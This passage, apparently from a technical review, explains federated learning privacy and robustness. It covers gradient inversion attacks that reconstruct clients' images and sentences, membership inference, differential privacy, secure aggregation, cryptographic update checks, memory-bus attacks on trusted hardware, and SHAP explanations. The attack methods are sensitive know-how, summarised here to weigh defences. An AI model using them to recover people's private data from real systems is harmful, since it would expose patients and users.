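In the clinic example, Clinic A's update revealed only one number, its patients' average stay, because the model had only one weight. A neural network's update contains a number for every weight, often millions, and researchers have used such updates to reconstruct whole images and sentences.

### How a gradient reveals its input

Suppose Clinic A uses a slightly larger model. It multiplies each entry in a patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more number, the bias. The clinic trains on one patient, who is 70 years old and has a temperature of 39 °C. The model predicts a stay of 8 days but the patient stayed 12, so the error is −4. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times the entry that the weight multiplies, and the gradient for the bias is the error itself:

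- Age: −4 × 70 = −280
- Temperature: −4 × 39 = −156
- Bias: −4

Anyone who sees these gradients can divide the age and temperature gradients by the bias gradient to recover the age, 70, and the temperature, 39. The global model predicts a stay of 8 days for that record, and correcting the prediction by the error gives the actual stay of 12 days.

In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same calculation for neural networks. It works for a neuron in a fully connected layer, where each neuron combines all the layer's inputs, as long as only one training example activates that neuron. In the first layer, the division gives the example itself. In a later layer, it gives the earlier layers' output for that example, and the attacker has to reconstruct the example from that output.

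Dividing the age gradient by the bias gradient doesn't recover a patient's age when the gradients are averaged over patients of different ages. Suppose the clinic also trains on a 40-year-old whose stay the model underestimates by one day. The average gradient is now −160 for age and −2.5 for the bias, and dividing them gives 64, which is neither patient's age.

### Gradient inversion

Attackers can instead search for data that would produce the gradient they observed. This is gradient inversion, and its basic form has four steps:

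1. Start with a random guess at the client's data.
2. Compute the gradient that the guess would produce in the global model.
3. Measure how far this gradient is from the client's.
4. Change the guess slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat from step 2.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that a single attack run takes about 10,000 repetitions. Attacks on images usually also favour smooth guesses, because real photographs have fewer abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels than random noise.

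Larger batches make the search harder because more combinations of examples fit the same average gradient. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error. Part of this limit grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. Their proof assumes that the search has a simple bowl-shaped objective, which neural networks do not generally provide, but their experiments showed the same trend. They also found reconstruction harder when many images in a batch have the same label and when the model is already well trained, because different examples then produce similar gradients.

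The gradient is even harder to recover when a client takes several local steps. When Clinic A took two steps, its copy of the one-weight model went from 8 to 10 and then to 11, with gradients of −4 and −2. An attacker who assumes both steps used the same gradient gets −3 and infers an average stay of 11 days instead of 12. In this model, an attacker who knows the number of steps can correct the mistake, because each step halves the distance between the weight and the average stay. Neural networks have no such formula, so attackers often use the average gradient as an approximation.

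Averaging over clients has much the same effect as a larger batch.

### Three kinds of attacker

A curious server follows the protocol but examines each client's update for private information. A malicious server also sets the global model's weights so that the updates reveal more about the clients' data. A curious client cannot see other clients' updates, so it has to infer what it can from the change between successive global models.

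*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) and *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) show how a curious server can reconstruct text. ARES (Gong and colleagues, 2026) needs a malicious server and works mainly on images. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows how a curious client can reconstruct text.

The overlap scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the original wording a reconstruction contains. A token is a word or part of a word.

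| Attack | Attacker | What the attacker needs | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | Curious server | One client's gradient | Overlap of 76.4 for batches of 16 film reviews (GPT-J 6B) |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Curious server | One client's gradient, the batch size and the length of each text | Overlap of 92.2 for batches of eight 16-token texts (Gemma 3 4B) |
| Gong and colleagues | Malicious server | Control over the model's weights | Nearly exact copies from batches of 32 images (four-layer networks) |
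| Shrikanth and colleagues | Curious client | Two successive global models, the learning rate and the number of clients | 100 of 128 short texts recovered exactly (Pythia 160M) |

### Recovering other clients' sentences

Shrikanth and colleagues begin with the same subtraction that Clinic B could use against Clinic A, and then separate the remaining mixture into sentences:

1. The client works out the average gradient from the old and new global models. It multiplies this by the number of clients and subtracts its own gradient, which leaves the sum of everyone else's.
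2. It lists the tokens in the other clients' texts. The models in the main tests have a separate row of input weights for each token, and only the rows for tokens in the training text have a gradient. In one test, this revealed 866 of 921 tokens and no false ones.
3. It combines the tokens into candidate sentences. The output layer's gradient indicates which sentence beginnings each token followed, and the language model helps to pick fluent continuations.
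4. It computes the gradient that each candidate would produce. It accepts a candidate only if this gradient is present in the mixture at a consistent strength for at least three tokens, including one near the end.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and searches again in what is left.

Repeating the subtraction roughly doubled the number of texts recovered. When four other clients each held 32 film-review texts, the first pass recovered 51 of the 128 texts and later passes recovered another 49. From a similar mixture of emails, the attack recovered names, phone numbers and a street address.

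Earlier text attacks tend to fail once the number of tokens approaches the model's hidden dimension, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The film-review test had 2,048 tokens and a hidden dimension of 768. Shrikanth and colleagues report recovering up to 80.2% of sentences exactly with up to four times more tokens than the hidden dimension, while the three older attacks they tried recovered none. However, one of their tables lists 123 of 128 emails (96%) as recovered for a mixture the size of the film-review test, so the maximum seems to be higher for some texts.

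The attack depends on several conditions:

- **Full fine-tuning:** Clients train all the model's weights. The researchers did not report tests with LoRA.
- **Plain averages of raw gradients:** Each client computes one gradient from the model it downloaded, and the server averages the results. When the server used FedAdam, which rescales the change to each weight, the attack recovered nothing, although an attack designed for FedAdam might do better.
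- **A particular architecture:** The full method needs models such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which two main parts of each block work side by side. On GPT-2, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, of which only 38 were exact.
- **Limited amounts of text:** With 512 short texts in the mixture, recovery fell to just over 40%, and with much larger mixtures it approached zero. In a test of longer texts, a third of the accepted sentences were wrong at a limit of 96 tokens.

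Shrikanth and colleagues report identical recovery across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. This is surprising, because every step after the first uses changed weights, and their description of the attack covers only one gradient per client. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attack works on ordinary FedAvg.

The largest tests had 32 clients. That resembles a group of hospitals or law firms adapting a language model together, but it is far fewer than the 6,500 phones in each round of Google's Japanese keyboard project.

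### What a server can recover

A curious server has an easier task because it can read one client's update at a time. Li and Li recover text by narrowing down the likely tokens, building candidate sentences, and then picking the few whose gradients add up to the observed gradient. On batches of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, their overlap score was 76.4, against 31.6 for the strongest earlier method. They label this score ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared sequence of words, in one table, but give most of the same figures as ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, in another, so it is unclear which one they measured.

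Local training barely hindered this attack. On a smaller model, word overlap fell only from 99.1 after two passes through the clients' data to 95.7 after 20. This conflicts with the advice of Guo and colleagues, who recommend several local steps as protection based on experiments with images. The results may differ partly because text consists of a limited set of tokens. An attacker can test whether an exact sentence matches the gradient, whereas many slightly different images produce almost the same gradient.

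When Shrikanth and colleagues rebuilt Li and Li's method and ran it from a client's position, it recovered no sentence exactly. The comparison is not decisive, because they did not have the original code and a sentence with a single wrong token counts as a failure.

The malicious server in Gong and colleagues' attack uses the same division as the one-layer example. It sets a layer's biases so that each neuron starts responding at a different level, which makes it possible to separate most images from the rest of the batch. Dividing the gradients then gives the layer's input for each separated image. The attack searches for the simplest image that would produce this input, since photographs can usually be described with far fewer numbers than they have pixels.

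PSNR measures the quality of the reconstructed photographs, and a ten-point increase means a tenth of the squared error. On batches of 32 everyday photographs, the attack scored 104.9, compared with 19.1 for the best competing attack. It still scored 41.6 on batches of 256.

A server that manipulates the model takes a greater risk of discovery. Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can inspect the model they receive. ARES keeps the agreed architecture, so a check of the model's structure would not reveal the attack. However, it gives every neuron in a layer the same weights and varies only the biases, which a client could notice by examining them. Phone users are unlikely to check, but a hospital's technical staff could automate the test.

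### Tests under realistic conditions

Two broad reviews found gradient inversion less dangerous in practice than early demonstrations suggested. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the threat to practical systems as limited. Guo and colleagues conclude that the most practical approach, searching for data that would produce the same update, performs poorly, while stronger methods need extra data, special model designs or a malicious server.

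Valadi and colleagues tested whether a curious server could reconstruct clients' images from their model updates, under conditions that favoured the server. Each client trained for a single step, in most tests on a single image, and the server knew the correct label. Of five modern image classifiers, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to its batch reduced the reconstruction almost entirely to noise. Three models that locate objects in photographs also resisted reconstruction when clients trained them in the usual way.

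Small design choices strongly affected whether private images could be recovered. Many networks rescale their internal values during training using statistics from the current batch, which makes the gradient depend on the private image in a more complicated way. Two models that had resisted attack became vulnerable when clients used fixed statistics instead. In a version of ResNet-18, an older network, the order of this rescaling and another operation alone determined whether recognisable images leaked.

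These results are reassuring about large, modern image models with an honest server. They are less reassuring for hospitals, because medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the vulnerable cases, as Valadi and colleagues acknowledge. The study tried one target image per setting, excluded attackers who have a separate model of what the data look like, and did not test text, where the attacks of 2026 are strongest. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a company that develops federated learning software.

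Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose personal information through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project. Their data were tables of patient records, so results for images are weak evidence of whether the authority was right.

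### Why hiding individual updates is not enough

Secure aggregation can keep a curious server from reading any single update, which blocks the basic form of the attacks by Li and Li and by Kalikman and colleagues. The server still learns the sum of the updates, and every client can calculate it from two successive global models. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues needs only this sum.

A malicious server can also keep each client's contribution separate within the sum. Gong and colleagues combined ARES with an earlier technique in which the server sends each client a version of the model with only a few active image filters, different for every client. The clients' gradients therefore end up in different places and do not mix when added. With ten clients and 320 images in total, the average PSNR was 53.7.

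Secure aggregation therefore protects private data best when it sums updates from many honest clients that all receive the same model. Even then, it does not limit what the sum reveals.

### Membership inference and differential privacy

A membership inference attack determines whether a particular record was in the training data, which can expose private information without reconstructing any data. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so an unusually low loss on someone's record suggests that the model trained on it. In the Swedish project, membership alone would have revealed that a person had heart failure.

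Differential privacy limits both kinds of attack. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections of data D and D′ that differ only by the presence of one client, and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy requires a result to be almost as likely without a client's data as with it. A smaller ε makes the guarantee stricter, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The guarantee can cover a single record instead of a whole client. Protecting one patient requires much less noise than protecting a hospital's entire database.

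For membership inference, the formula means that the share of members an attacker correctly identifies is at most e^ε times the share of non-members the attacker wrongly accuses, plus δ. If the attacker wrongly accuses 1% of non-members, ε = 1 limits correct identifications to about 2.7% of members. With ε = 5, the limit is above 100%, so it does not constrain the attacker at that rate of false accusations.

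#### Clipping and noise

A server usually achieves differential privacy in four steps:

1. It shortens any update longer than a limit C, exactly as in norm bounding.
2. It adds up the updates.
3. It adds random noise to every weight in the sum, with a standard deviation of z × C.
4. It divides the result by the number of clients and changes the global model accordingly.

Clipping ensures that no client can change the sum by more than C, and the noise hides changes of that size, so both are needed. Clipping had no effect on Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, but every noise level they tested reduced exact recovery to zero.

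Noise that stops one attack may not stop another. Kalikman and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing token tests of an earlier method with a gradual search that tolerates errors in the gradient. With a single 16-token text and noise of 0.001 per weight, the earlier method recovered nothing, while theirs recovered text with a word overlap of 71.1 with the original. With eight texts, the overlap fell to 19.4. They did not clip the gradients or calculate ε, so these results do not show that their attack defeats differential privacy. A small ε limits how much any attack can reveal, including future ones.

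The privacy guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it, the guarantee protects against people who see the resulting models, but the server can still read the original updates. Clients can add noise themselves, but the total noise is then larger. Suppose ten clients clip their updates to a length of 2 and z is 1. Noise added by the server has a standard deviation of 2/10 = 0.2 in the average, while noise added separately by each client has a standard deviation of 2/√10, or about 0.63.

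#### What the noise costs

Large federations can tolerate much stronger privacy protection than small ones. The server's noise of 0.2 applies to every weight, so for a model with a million weights its total length is about 0.2 × √1,000,000 = 200. The average update has a length of at most 2, so the noise is at least 100 times longer. With 6,500 clients and the same settings, the length of the noise is about 0.3. Hospitals also take part in every round, and each round reveals a little more about their data, so they need more noise per round than phones that rarely participate to reach the same ε.

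Experiments confirm a trade-off between privacy and accuracy, but they also show that some noise can be added with little loss of accuracy. Kalikman and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to answer questions and found that accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01 per weight, ten times the highest level they tested their attack against. In Gong and colleagues' tests, recovered images still had a PSNR of about 20 at ε = 10, and lowering ε further significantly reduced the model's accuracy.

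Gboard is the best-known deployment. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe more than twenty language models that Google trained with clipping and noise. They first trained the models on public text, which reduces how much accuracy the noise costs, and reported that the models remained useful. They express the guarantee as ρ, a measure that is easier to add up over many rounds, and their values lie between 0.2 and 2. The standard conversion is

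ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

For δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this gives an ε of about 4.5 for the strictest models and 15.6 for the loosest. At 4.5, an attacker who mistakes 1% of non-members for members could in theory identify up to about 90% of members. At 15.6, the formula sets no useful limit unless the attacker mistakes fewer than about one in six million non-members for members. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker, who sees only the finished keyboard model, would probably be much less accurate.

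## Checking updates the server cannot see

Secure aggregation protects clients by letting the server learn only the sum of their updates, but it also stops the server from finding a bad update among the good ones.

### How masks hide an update

Suppose three clients hold the numbers 2, 5 and 8. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret number, called a mask. Clients 1 and 2 choose 4, clients 1 and 3 choose 1, and clients 2 and 3 choose 3. In each pair, one client adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

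- Client 1 sends 2 + 4 + 1 = 7.
- Client 2 sends 5 − 4 + 3 = 4.
- Client 3 sends 8 − 1 − 3 = 4.

The masks cancel when the server adds the three messages, so it gets 7 + 4 + 4 = 15, the same total as 2 + 5 + 8. Clients 2 and 3 both sent 4, although they hold different numbers.

Masks as small as these would still leak some information. Real systems round each weight to a whole number and calculate modulo a large number, so that values wrap round to 0 like the hours on a clock. If the modulus is 1,000 and each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, then each client's message is also equally likely to be any of those numbers, whatever the client's weight is. Every weight needs its own mask, but two clients can generate the same long list of masks from one short random seed, so they only have to agree on the seed.

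If client 2 tells the server its masks, the server still doesn't know the mask that clients 1 and 3 share. It can only subtract client 2's number from the total and learn that the other two numbers add up to 10. If clients 2 and 3 both tell the server their masks, it can work out client 1's number.

### Clients that disappear

Suppose client 3 loses its connection after the clients have agreed on their masks. The server receives 7 and 4, which add up to 11, but the unmasked values of clients 1 and 2 add up to only 7. The extra 4 is the sum of two masks, 1 and 3, that client 3 would have subtracted.

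*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al., 2017) solves this problem with secret sharing. Before sending anything, each client splits its secrets into pieces and gives them to other clients. For example, a client can hide the secret 4 as the starting height of the line 4 + 3x, and give three other clients the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 13. Any two of them can work out the line and its starting height, but one height alone is consistent with any starting height. When client 3 disappears, the remaining clients send the server their pieces of client 3's secrets. The server then recalculates the missing masks and corrects the total to 7.

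This repair can expose client 3's update if the client was only slow. When its message of 4 arrives later, the server can use the recovered masks to compute 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. Each client therefore also adds a private mask, which it shares with nobody, and splits the secret behind that mask too. The other clients help the server remove the shared masks of a client that dropped out, or the private mask of a client that took part, but never both for the same client.

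*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) avoids leftover masks by giving each client its own key. In simplified form, the clients holding 2, 5 and 8 add the keys 10, 20 and 30 and send 12, 25 and 38. The server adds these to get 75 and subtracts the sum of the keys, 60, to find the total of 15. To provide that sum, each client splits its key among a committee of other clients. The committee members add up the pieces they hold, and the server combines their answers into 60 without learning any single key. A client that disappears before sending anything has no effect on the total. The committee's work doesn't grow with the model, because a key has 256 numbers however long the update is.

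### What the server can no longer check

Suppose client 3 replaces its 8 with 800. It sends 800 − 1 − 3 = 796, which looks like any other message if the masks are large enough. The total becomes 807. The server may flag this as too high, but it can't identify the client responsible, and a smaller false value would not stand out even in the total.

Most defences against bad updates fail here because they need access to individual updates. The median requires sorting the updates, Krum measures the distances between them, and norm bounding scales down the large ones. The server could ask clients to scale down their own updates, but an attacker would ignore the request. A malicious client can also mask its update incorrectly, which makes the whole total random.

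### Proving that an update is short

With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can show that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. The client first publishes a commitment, a number that hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later. A common commitment to a value v is

G^v × H^r

where G and H are public and r is a random number that only the client knows. The random r hides v. To claim a different value later, the client would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

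Suppose the limit is 10 and client 3 holds 8. Every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, so the client can always fill the gap between 8² and 10²:

10² = 8² + 6² + 0² + 0² + 0²

It commits to these numbers and proves that the equation holds. With 800 instead of 8, the gap would be 100 − 640,000, and no squares add up to a negative number. For an update x with many weights and a limit B on its length, the equation becomes

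B² = ‖x‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

A client could exploit the modular arithmetic, because a very large number can wrap around to a small one. The client therefore also proves that its numbers are too small to wrap around. It must also prove that the update it encrypted is the one it committed to. Otherwise it could prove the length of a harmless update and send a different one.

Several systems use such proofs. In RoFL and ACORN-detect, the server has to abandon the aggregation when it detects a cheating client, according to Ma and colleagues. One malicious client could therefore keep blocking the training. EIFFeL can check more than length, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. ACORN-robust removes cheating clients and continues, but with 1,000 clients it usually needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages between the server and the clients.

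Armadillo needs three exchanges:

1. Each client sends its encrypted update, commitments and proofs, along with encrypted pieces of its key for the committee. The server discards clients whose proofs fail.
2. Committee members check the pieces they received. A member who finds a bad piece sends the server a complaint with evidence, so a malicious member cannot get an honest client excluded by lying.
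3. The server announces which clients remain. The committee members add up the pieces from exactly those clients, and the server works out the total even if some members send wrong answers or none.

The server has to wait for slow clients in each exchange, so fewer exchanges save time and give clients fewer chances to drop out. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds to add up one set of updates, while ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds. The ACORN-robust figures are partly estimates because its designers had not implemented it.

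Most of a client's computation goes into the proofs. On one core of a recent Apple processor, the client's computation took 1.1 seconds for an update of about 1,000 weights and 15 seconds for one of about 16,000. If the time grew in proportion, a million weights would take about 15 minutes, and longer on an older phone. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models. In their tests, each number in an update had to be a whole number from −6 to 6 so that the total stayed within range. They did not measure how such coarse rounding affects a model's accuracy.

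The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, although it may try to learn clients' private data and collude with some clients. A server that breaks the protocol could attach a wrong commitment to an honest client's key piece, and the committee member's complaint would then reveal the piece. RoFL and ACORN-detect are claimed to protect privacy even against a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues point out that nobody has formally proved these claims.

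A malicious server can also bypass secure aggregation by sending each client a different model. Ma and colleagues suggest that each client send the committee a hash, a short fingerprint of the model it received. The committee would then exclude any client whose hash differs from the majority's.

### Why a valid proof does not make an update honest

A norm proof covers only the length of an update. If the limit is 10, client 3 can send −10 instead of 8 and still give a valid proof, since (−10)² equals 10². This changes the total from 15 to −3. The proof also doesn't show how the client produced the update. A client that trained on false labels, or did not train at all, can prove the length of its update as easily as an honest client can.

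In *SLVR*, Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage short but malicious updates can do. They simulated 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and a server that rejected any update longer than a multiple of the previous round's median length. Against random noise, reversed signs and flipped labels, accuracy on CIFAR10 stayed between 78% and 79%. When the attackers knew the rule and looked for the most harmful update that would pass, accuracy fell to 21.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. On handwritten digits, the same kind of attack reduced accuracy only to 88.3%.

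These results look much worse than those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found that norm bounding usually kept the loss below one point even when attackers knew the rule. But at most 1% of their clients were malicious, and their server shortened long updates instead of rejecting them. A norm proof is therefore probably useful in a large federation where attackers are rare, but much less so in a small one where one member in ten is malicious.

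A length limit can also exclude honest clients. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues gave every client handwritten digits, then switched some clients to photographs of house numbers. The new data produced much longer updates. Limits based on a fixed public dataset rejected all of these updates, so the model could not learn from the photographs. With norm proofs, the server would have no way to distinguish these clients from attackers, because it would receive only the result of the failed check.

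### Robust rules on hidden updates

More thorough checks are possible if several computers share the server's job. In SLVR, three of them do so. Each client splits every number into random parts, such as 8 = 50 + 31 − 73, and distributes the parts so that no single computer can put the number back together. By exchanging messages, the computers can add, multiply and compare the hidden numbers, and so carry out a whole calculation without seeing its inputs. This is called secure multiparty computation. A round of training then goes as follows:

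1. Each client sends its update and a few of its training examples in this split form.
2. The computers find the median length of the updates and mark those that are much longer.
3. They test each client's model on examples from a random group of clients. A model scores well if it is more accurate than the previous global model. The group is large enough to have an honest majority, and the computers ignore the highest and lowest scores.
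4. They keep the updates with the best scores that also passed the length check, and reveal only the resulting global model.

Accuracy on CIFAR10 was 73.3% against attackers who knew the rules, compared with 21.8% under the length limit alone. This is good evidence for the method, because Choi and colleagues gave the attackers an extra advantage by letting them choose the score in any test that included a malicious client's examples. However, the server has to guess how many clients are malicious, and an honest hospital with unusual patients could score badly on other hospitals' examples.

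Clients must trust that no two of the three computers collude, since any two together could read every update. The pair could also read the training examples, which leave the clients in split form in this scheme.

The checks are slow for large models. For a small network that reads digits, with ten clients, they took 17 seconds over a simulated local network and 140 seconds over a simulated long-distance one. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, and 20 clients, they took 13 minutes over the local network and 72 minutes over the long-distance one. At 72 minutes per round, 500 rounds would take 25 days. Running the checks partly in parallel could shorten these times, but they assume that all three computers follow the protocol, and protecting against one that cheats would take longer.

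#### Letting clients score themselves

*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) saves time by having each client check its own update and prove that it did so correctly. One server holds a small reference dataset and publishes the update computed from it. Each client then computes a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between its own update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative.

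Suppose the reference update is (3, 4), which has length 5. A client with the update (6, 8) gets a score of 1 because its update points the same way, and the client's software shortens the update to the reference length. A client with (5, 0) gets 0.6. A client with (−300, −400) gets 0, so its update has no influence.

The client multiplies its rescaled update by the score, encrypts both the result and the score, and attaches a proof that it did all these steps correctly. One server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted values but cannot decrypt them. The other server holds the reference data and the decryption key but receives only the totals. If the two servers collude, they can read every client's contribution.

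This division of work makes the system about 85 times faster than having a server apply the same rule to fully encrypted updates. With 19,000 weights, a round took 38 seconds instead of 3,224. In the same comparison, RoFL took 122 to 131 seconds for its simpler length check. The proof is only 803 bytes long whatever the size of the model, but the encrypted update is much larger. For a model with 304,000 weights, each client sent 128 megabytes, about 100 times the size of the same update stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers. The server's checking time also grows with the number of clients, and it took 47 seconds to check the proofs from 128 of them.

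Fan and colleagues measured time and traffic, and relied on earlier research for evidence that the trust score stops attacks. One possible weakness is that an update can point partly in the right direction and still do harm, as the client with (5, 0) shows. An honest client whose data differ greatly from the reference dataset may get a score of zero.

### Proving what the server did

Clients may also want to check the server. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that lets a server prove it applied a robust rule correctly. The server reads every update, so the scheme hides updates only from other clients and outside auditors.

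Clients publish commitments to their updates. The server excludes any update whose direction differs too much from the average direction, then averages the rest. It publishes proofs that it followed this rule and used every valid submission. Anyone can check the proofs against the commitments.

The rule is simple because sorting values, as the median requires, or comparing every pair of updates, as Krum does, would take a lot of computation to prove. In tests with six attacks, three datasets and 10% to 40% malicious clients, its accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points below that of plain averaging without an attack, compared with 2.8 points for the median and 4.1 for Krum.

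The proofs hide which clients the server excluded, and how many, so that attackers cannot learn how much they can alter their updates before being excluded. As a result, an honest hospital also could not tell from the proofs if the rule excluded it in every round.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted execution environments can inspect updates without such heavy calculations. The processor keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside the chip. It also signs an attestation, a statement of which program is running, which clients can check before they allow the program to decrypt anything. The program can read each update individually, so it could apply the median, Krum or any other rule at close to normal speed.

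Google has used this approach on a large scale. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (2025) describes how Google used such hardware to find words that people type on Gboard but the keyboard doesn't know. Google also used it to train the Japanese keyboard model that Daly and colleagues described, for which phones uploaded encrypted examples instead of updates.

Clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. Two studies from 2025, *Battering RAM* and *TEE.fail*, showed how an attacker can exploit such access by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. The device in *Battering RAM* cost about $50 and worked on an older type of memory. The one in *TEE.fail* cost less than $1,000 and worked on the current type, DDR5.

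The attack in *TEE.fail* works because the processor always encrypts a given value at a given memory address the same way. An attacker who records the encrypted memory traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secret keys from them. The paper reports recovering keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections, including an attestation key used by Intel machines. With an attestation key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one, and clients would then send it data that its operator can read.

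Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. But staff at the company that runs the training have physical access to the hardware, which is supposed to keep phone users' data from them as well. The protection therefore depends partly on locks, cameras and staff checks at the data centre, which users cannot inspect.

### Costs and use outside the laboratory

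The table gives the reported overhead of the cryptographic schemes. The machines, models and numbers of clients differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The SLVR times are for the long-distance network.

| Scheme | Model and clients | Servers | Time per round | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armadillo | 1,000 to 16,000 weights, 1,000 clients | One, which follows the protocol | 37 to 55 s (simulated) | 166 to 660 KB per client |
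| ACORN-robust | 1,000 to 16,000 weights, 1,000 clients | One, which follows the protocol | At least 203 to 341 s (simulated) | – |
| RoFL | 19,000 weights | One | 122 to 131 s | – |
| ByzSFL | 19,000 weights | Two, which do not collude | 38 s | – |
| ByzSFL | 304,000 weights, 2 clients | Two, which do not collude | 166 s | 128 MB per client |
| SLVR | About 60,000 weights, 10 clients | Three, no two of which collude | 140 s | 69 MB |
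| SLVR | About 11 million weights, 20 clients | Three, no two of which collude | 72 min | 11.7 GB |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | 100,000 weights, 100 clients | One, which reads every update | 108 s to prove, 9 s to check (estimated) | – |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | 1 million weights, 1,000 clients | One, which reads every update | 30 min to prove, 14 min to check (estimated) | – |

Hospitals that spend months collecting scans may accept a few minutes per round, but that delay is much less practical for phones that train only while charging and idle. None of the experiments combined a million-weight model with thousands of clients, even though a phone keyboard needs both.

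Plain secure aggregation and trusted hardware are already deployed, but the schemes that check hidden updates are still research prototypes. Google used secure aggregation to train two of the more than twenty Gboard models that Xu, Zhang and colleagues described in 2023, and its newer system relies on trusted hardware. Among the checking schemes, Ma and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues each ran their benchmarks on a single personal computer. Several Armadillo researchers work at J.P. Morgan and several SLVR researchers work at Visa, but neither paper reports that the company uses the system.

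## Explaining predictions when the data stay apart

Once trained, the global model can be explained with the same tools as any other model, and anyone with a copy can change an input and see how the prediction changes. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, trained a fraud detector across five simulated banks, none of which had all four kinds of fraud in its training data. They then calculated attributions, scores for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. They had generated the fraud by fixed rules, so they knew which features should matter. Location scored highest for payments from the wrong place, and account age and amount scored highest for large payments from new accounts. The scores closely matched those of a model trained on all the data in one place.

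*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) also found that a central and a federated fraud model had the same ten most important features. Its three clients had similar data, and Roth and colleagues' transactions were synthetic, so neither study was a hard test of whether federated training changes a model's explanations. A review, *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calls that question "vastly underexplored".

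Federation also causes difficulties that have little to do with the model. Many explanation methods compare one person's prediction with other people's, but no single party holds everyone's records.

### How SHAP scores features

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is one of the most common attribution methods. It compares a prediction with the average prediction for a set of reference records, called background data, and divides the difference among the features.

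Suppose a model predicts a stay of 10 days for a patient and an average of 5 days for the reference patients. SHAP replaces some of the patient's values with reference values to measure what each one contributes. With only the patient's own age, the prediction is 6 days, and with only the patient's own temperature, it is 7. Age therefore adds 1 day if it comes first (from 5 to 6) and 3 days if it comes after temperature (from 7 to 10), so its score is the average, 2 days. Temperature adds 2 or 4 days, so its score is 3. The two scores add up to 5 days, the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference average.

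With more features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

F is the set of all features, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. f(S) is the average prediction when the patient's own values fill the features in S and reference values fill the rest. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 40 features, the sum for each score covers about 550 billion sets, so software usually estimates it. Decision trees have a faster exact method. The same formula can score clients instead of features.

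### Whose data serve as the reference

In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the reference average. Suppose a risk model has a weight of 0.02 on age. At a hospital where the mean age is 40, a 60-year-old gets 0.02 × (60 − 40) = +0.4 for age. At a hospital where the mean age is 70, the same patient gets −0.2. The model and its prediction are the same, but doctors at the first hospital would conclude that age raised the patient's risk, and doctors at the second would conclude that age lowered it.

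Both scores are correct, because the patient is older than most patients at the first hospital and younger than most at the second. According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice of reference data hardly matters as long as their distribution matches that of the model's training data. A hospital's own records often do not meet this condition when the federation's data are non-IID.

A common reference set would remove the disagreement. With reference patients whose mean age is 55, the patient gets +0.1 at both hospitals. *Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration* (2022) takes this approach in a related training method, using "anchor data" that all participants already share. In that method, part of each participant's model is specific to that participant, so scores for the same record can still differ.

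For a linear model, hospitals would need to share only their average values. Other models generally need whole reference records, which the hospitals formed a federation to avoid sharing. The 2024 review found no federated version of SHAP for reference data spread over several centres. It also advises against using training records as the reference, so a small hospital may have too few records left for reliable scores. Roth and colleagues could choose 500 reference samples freely because they had generated all the data.

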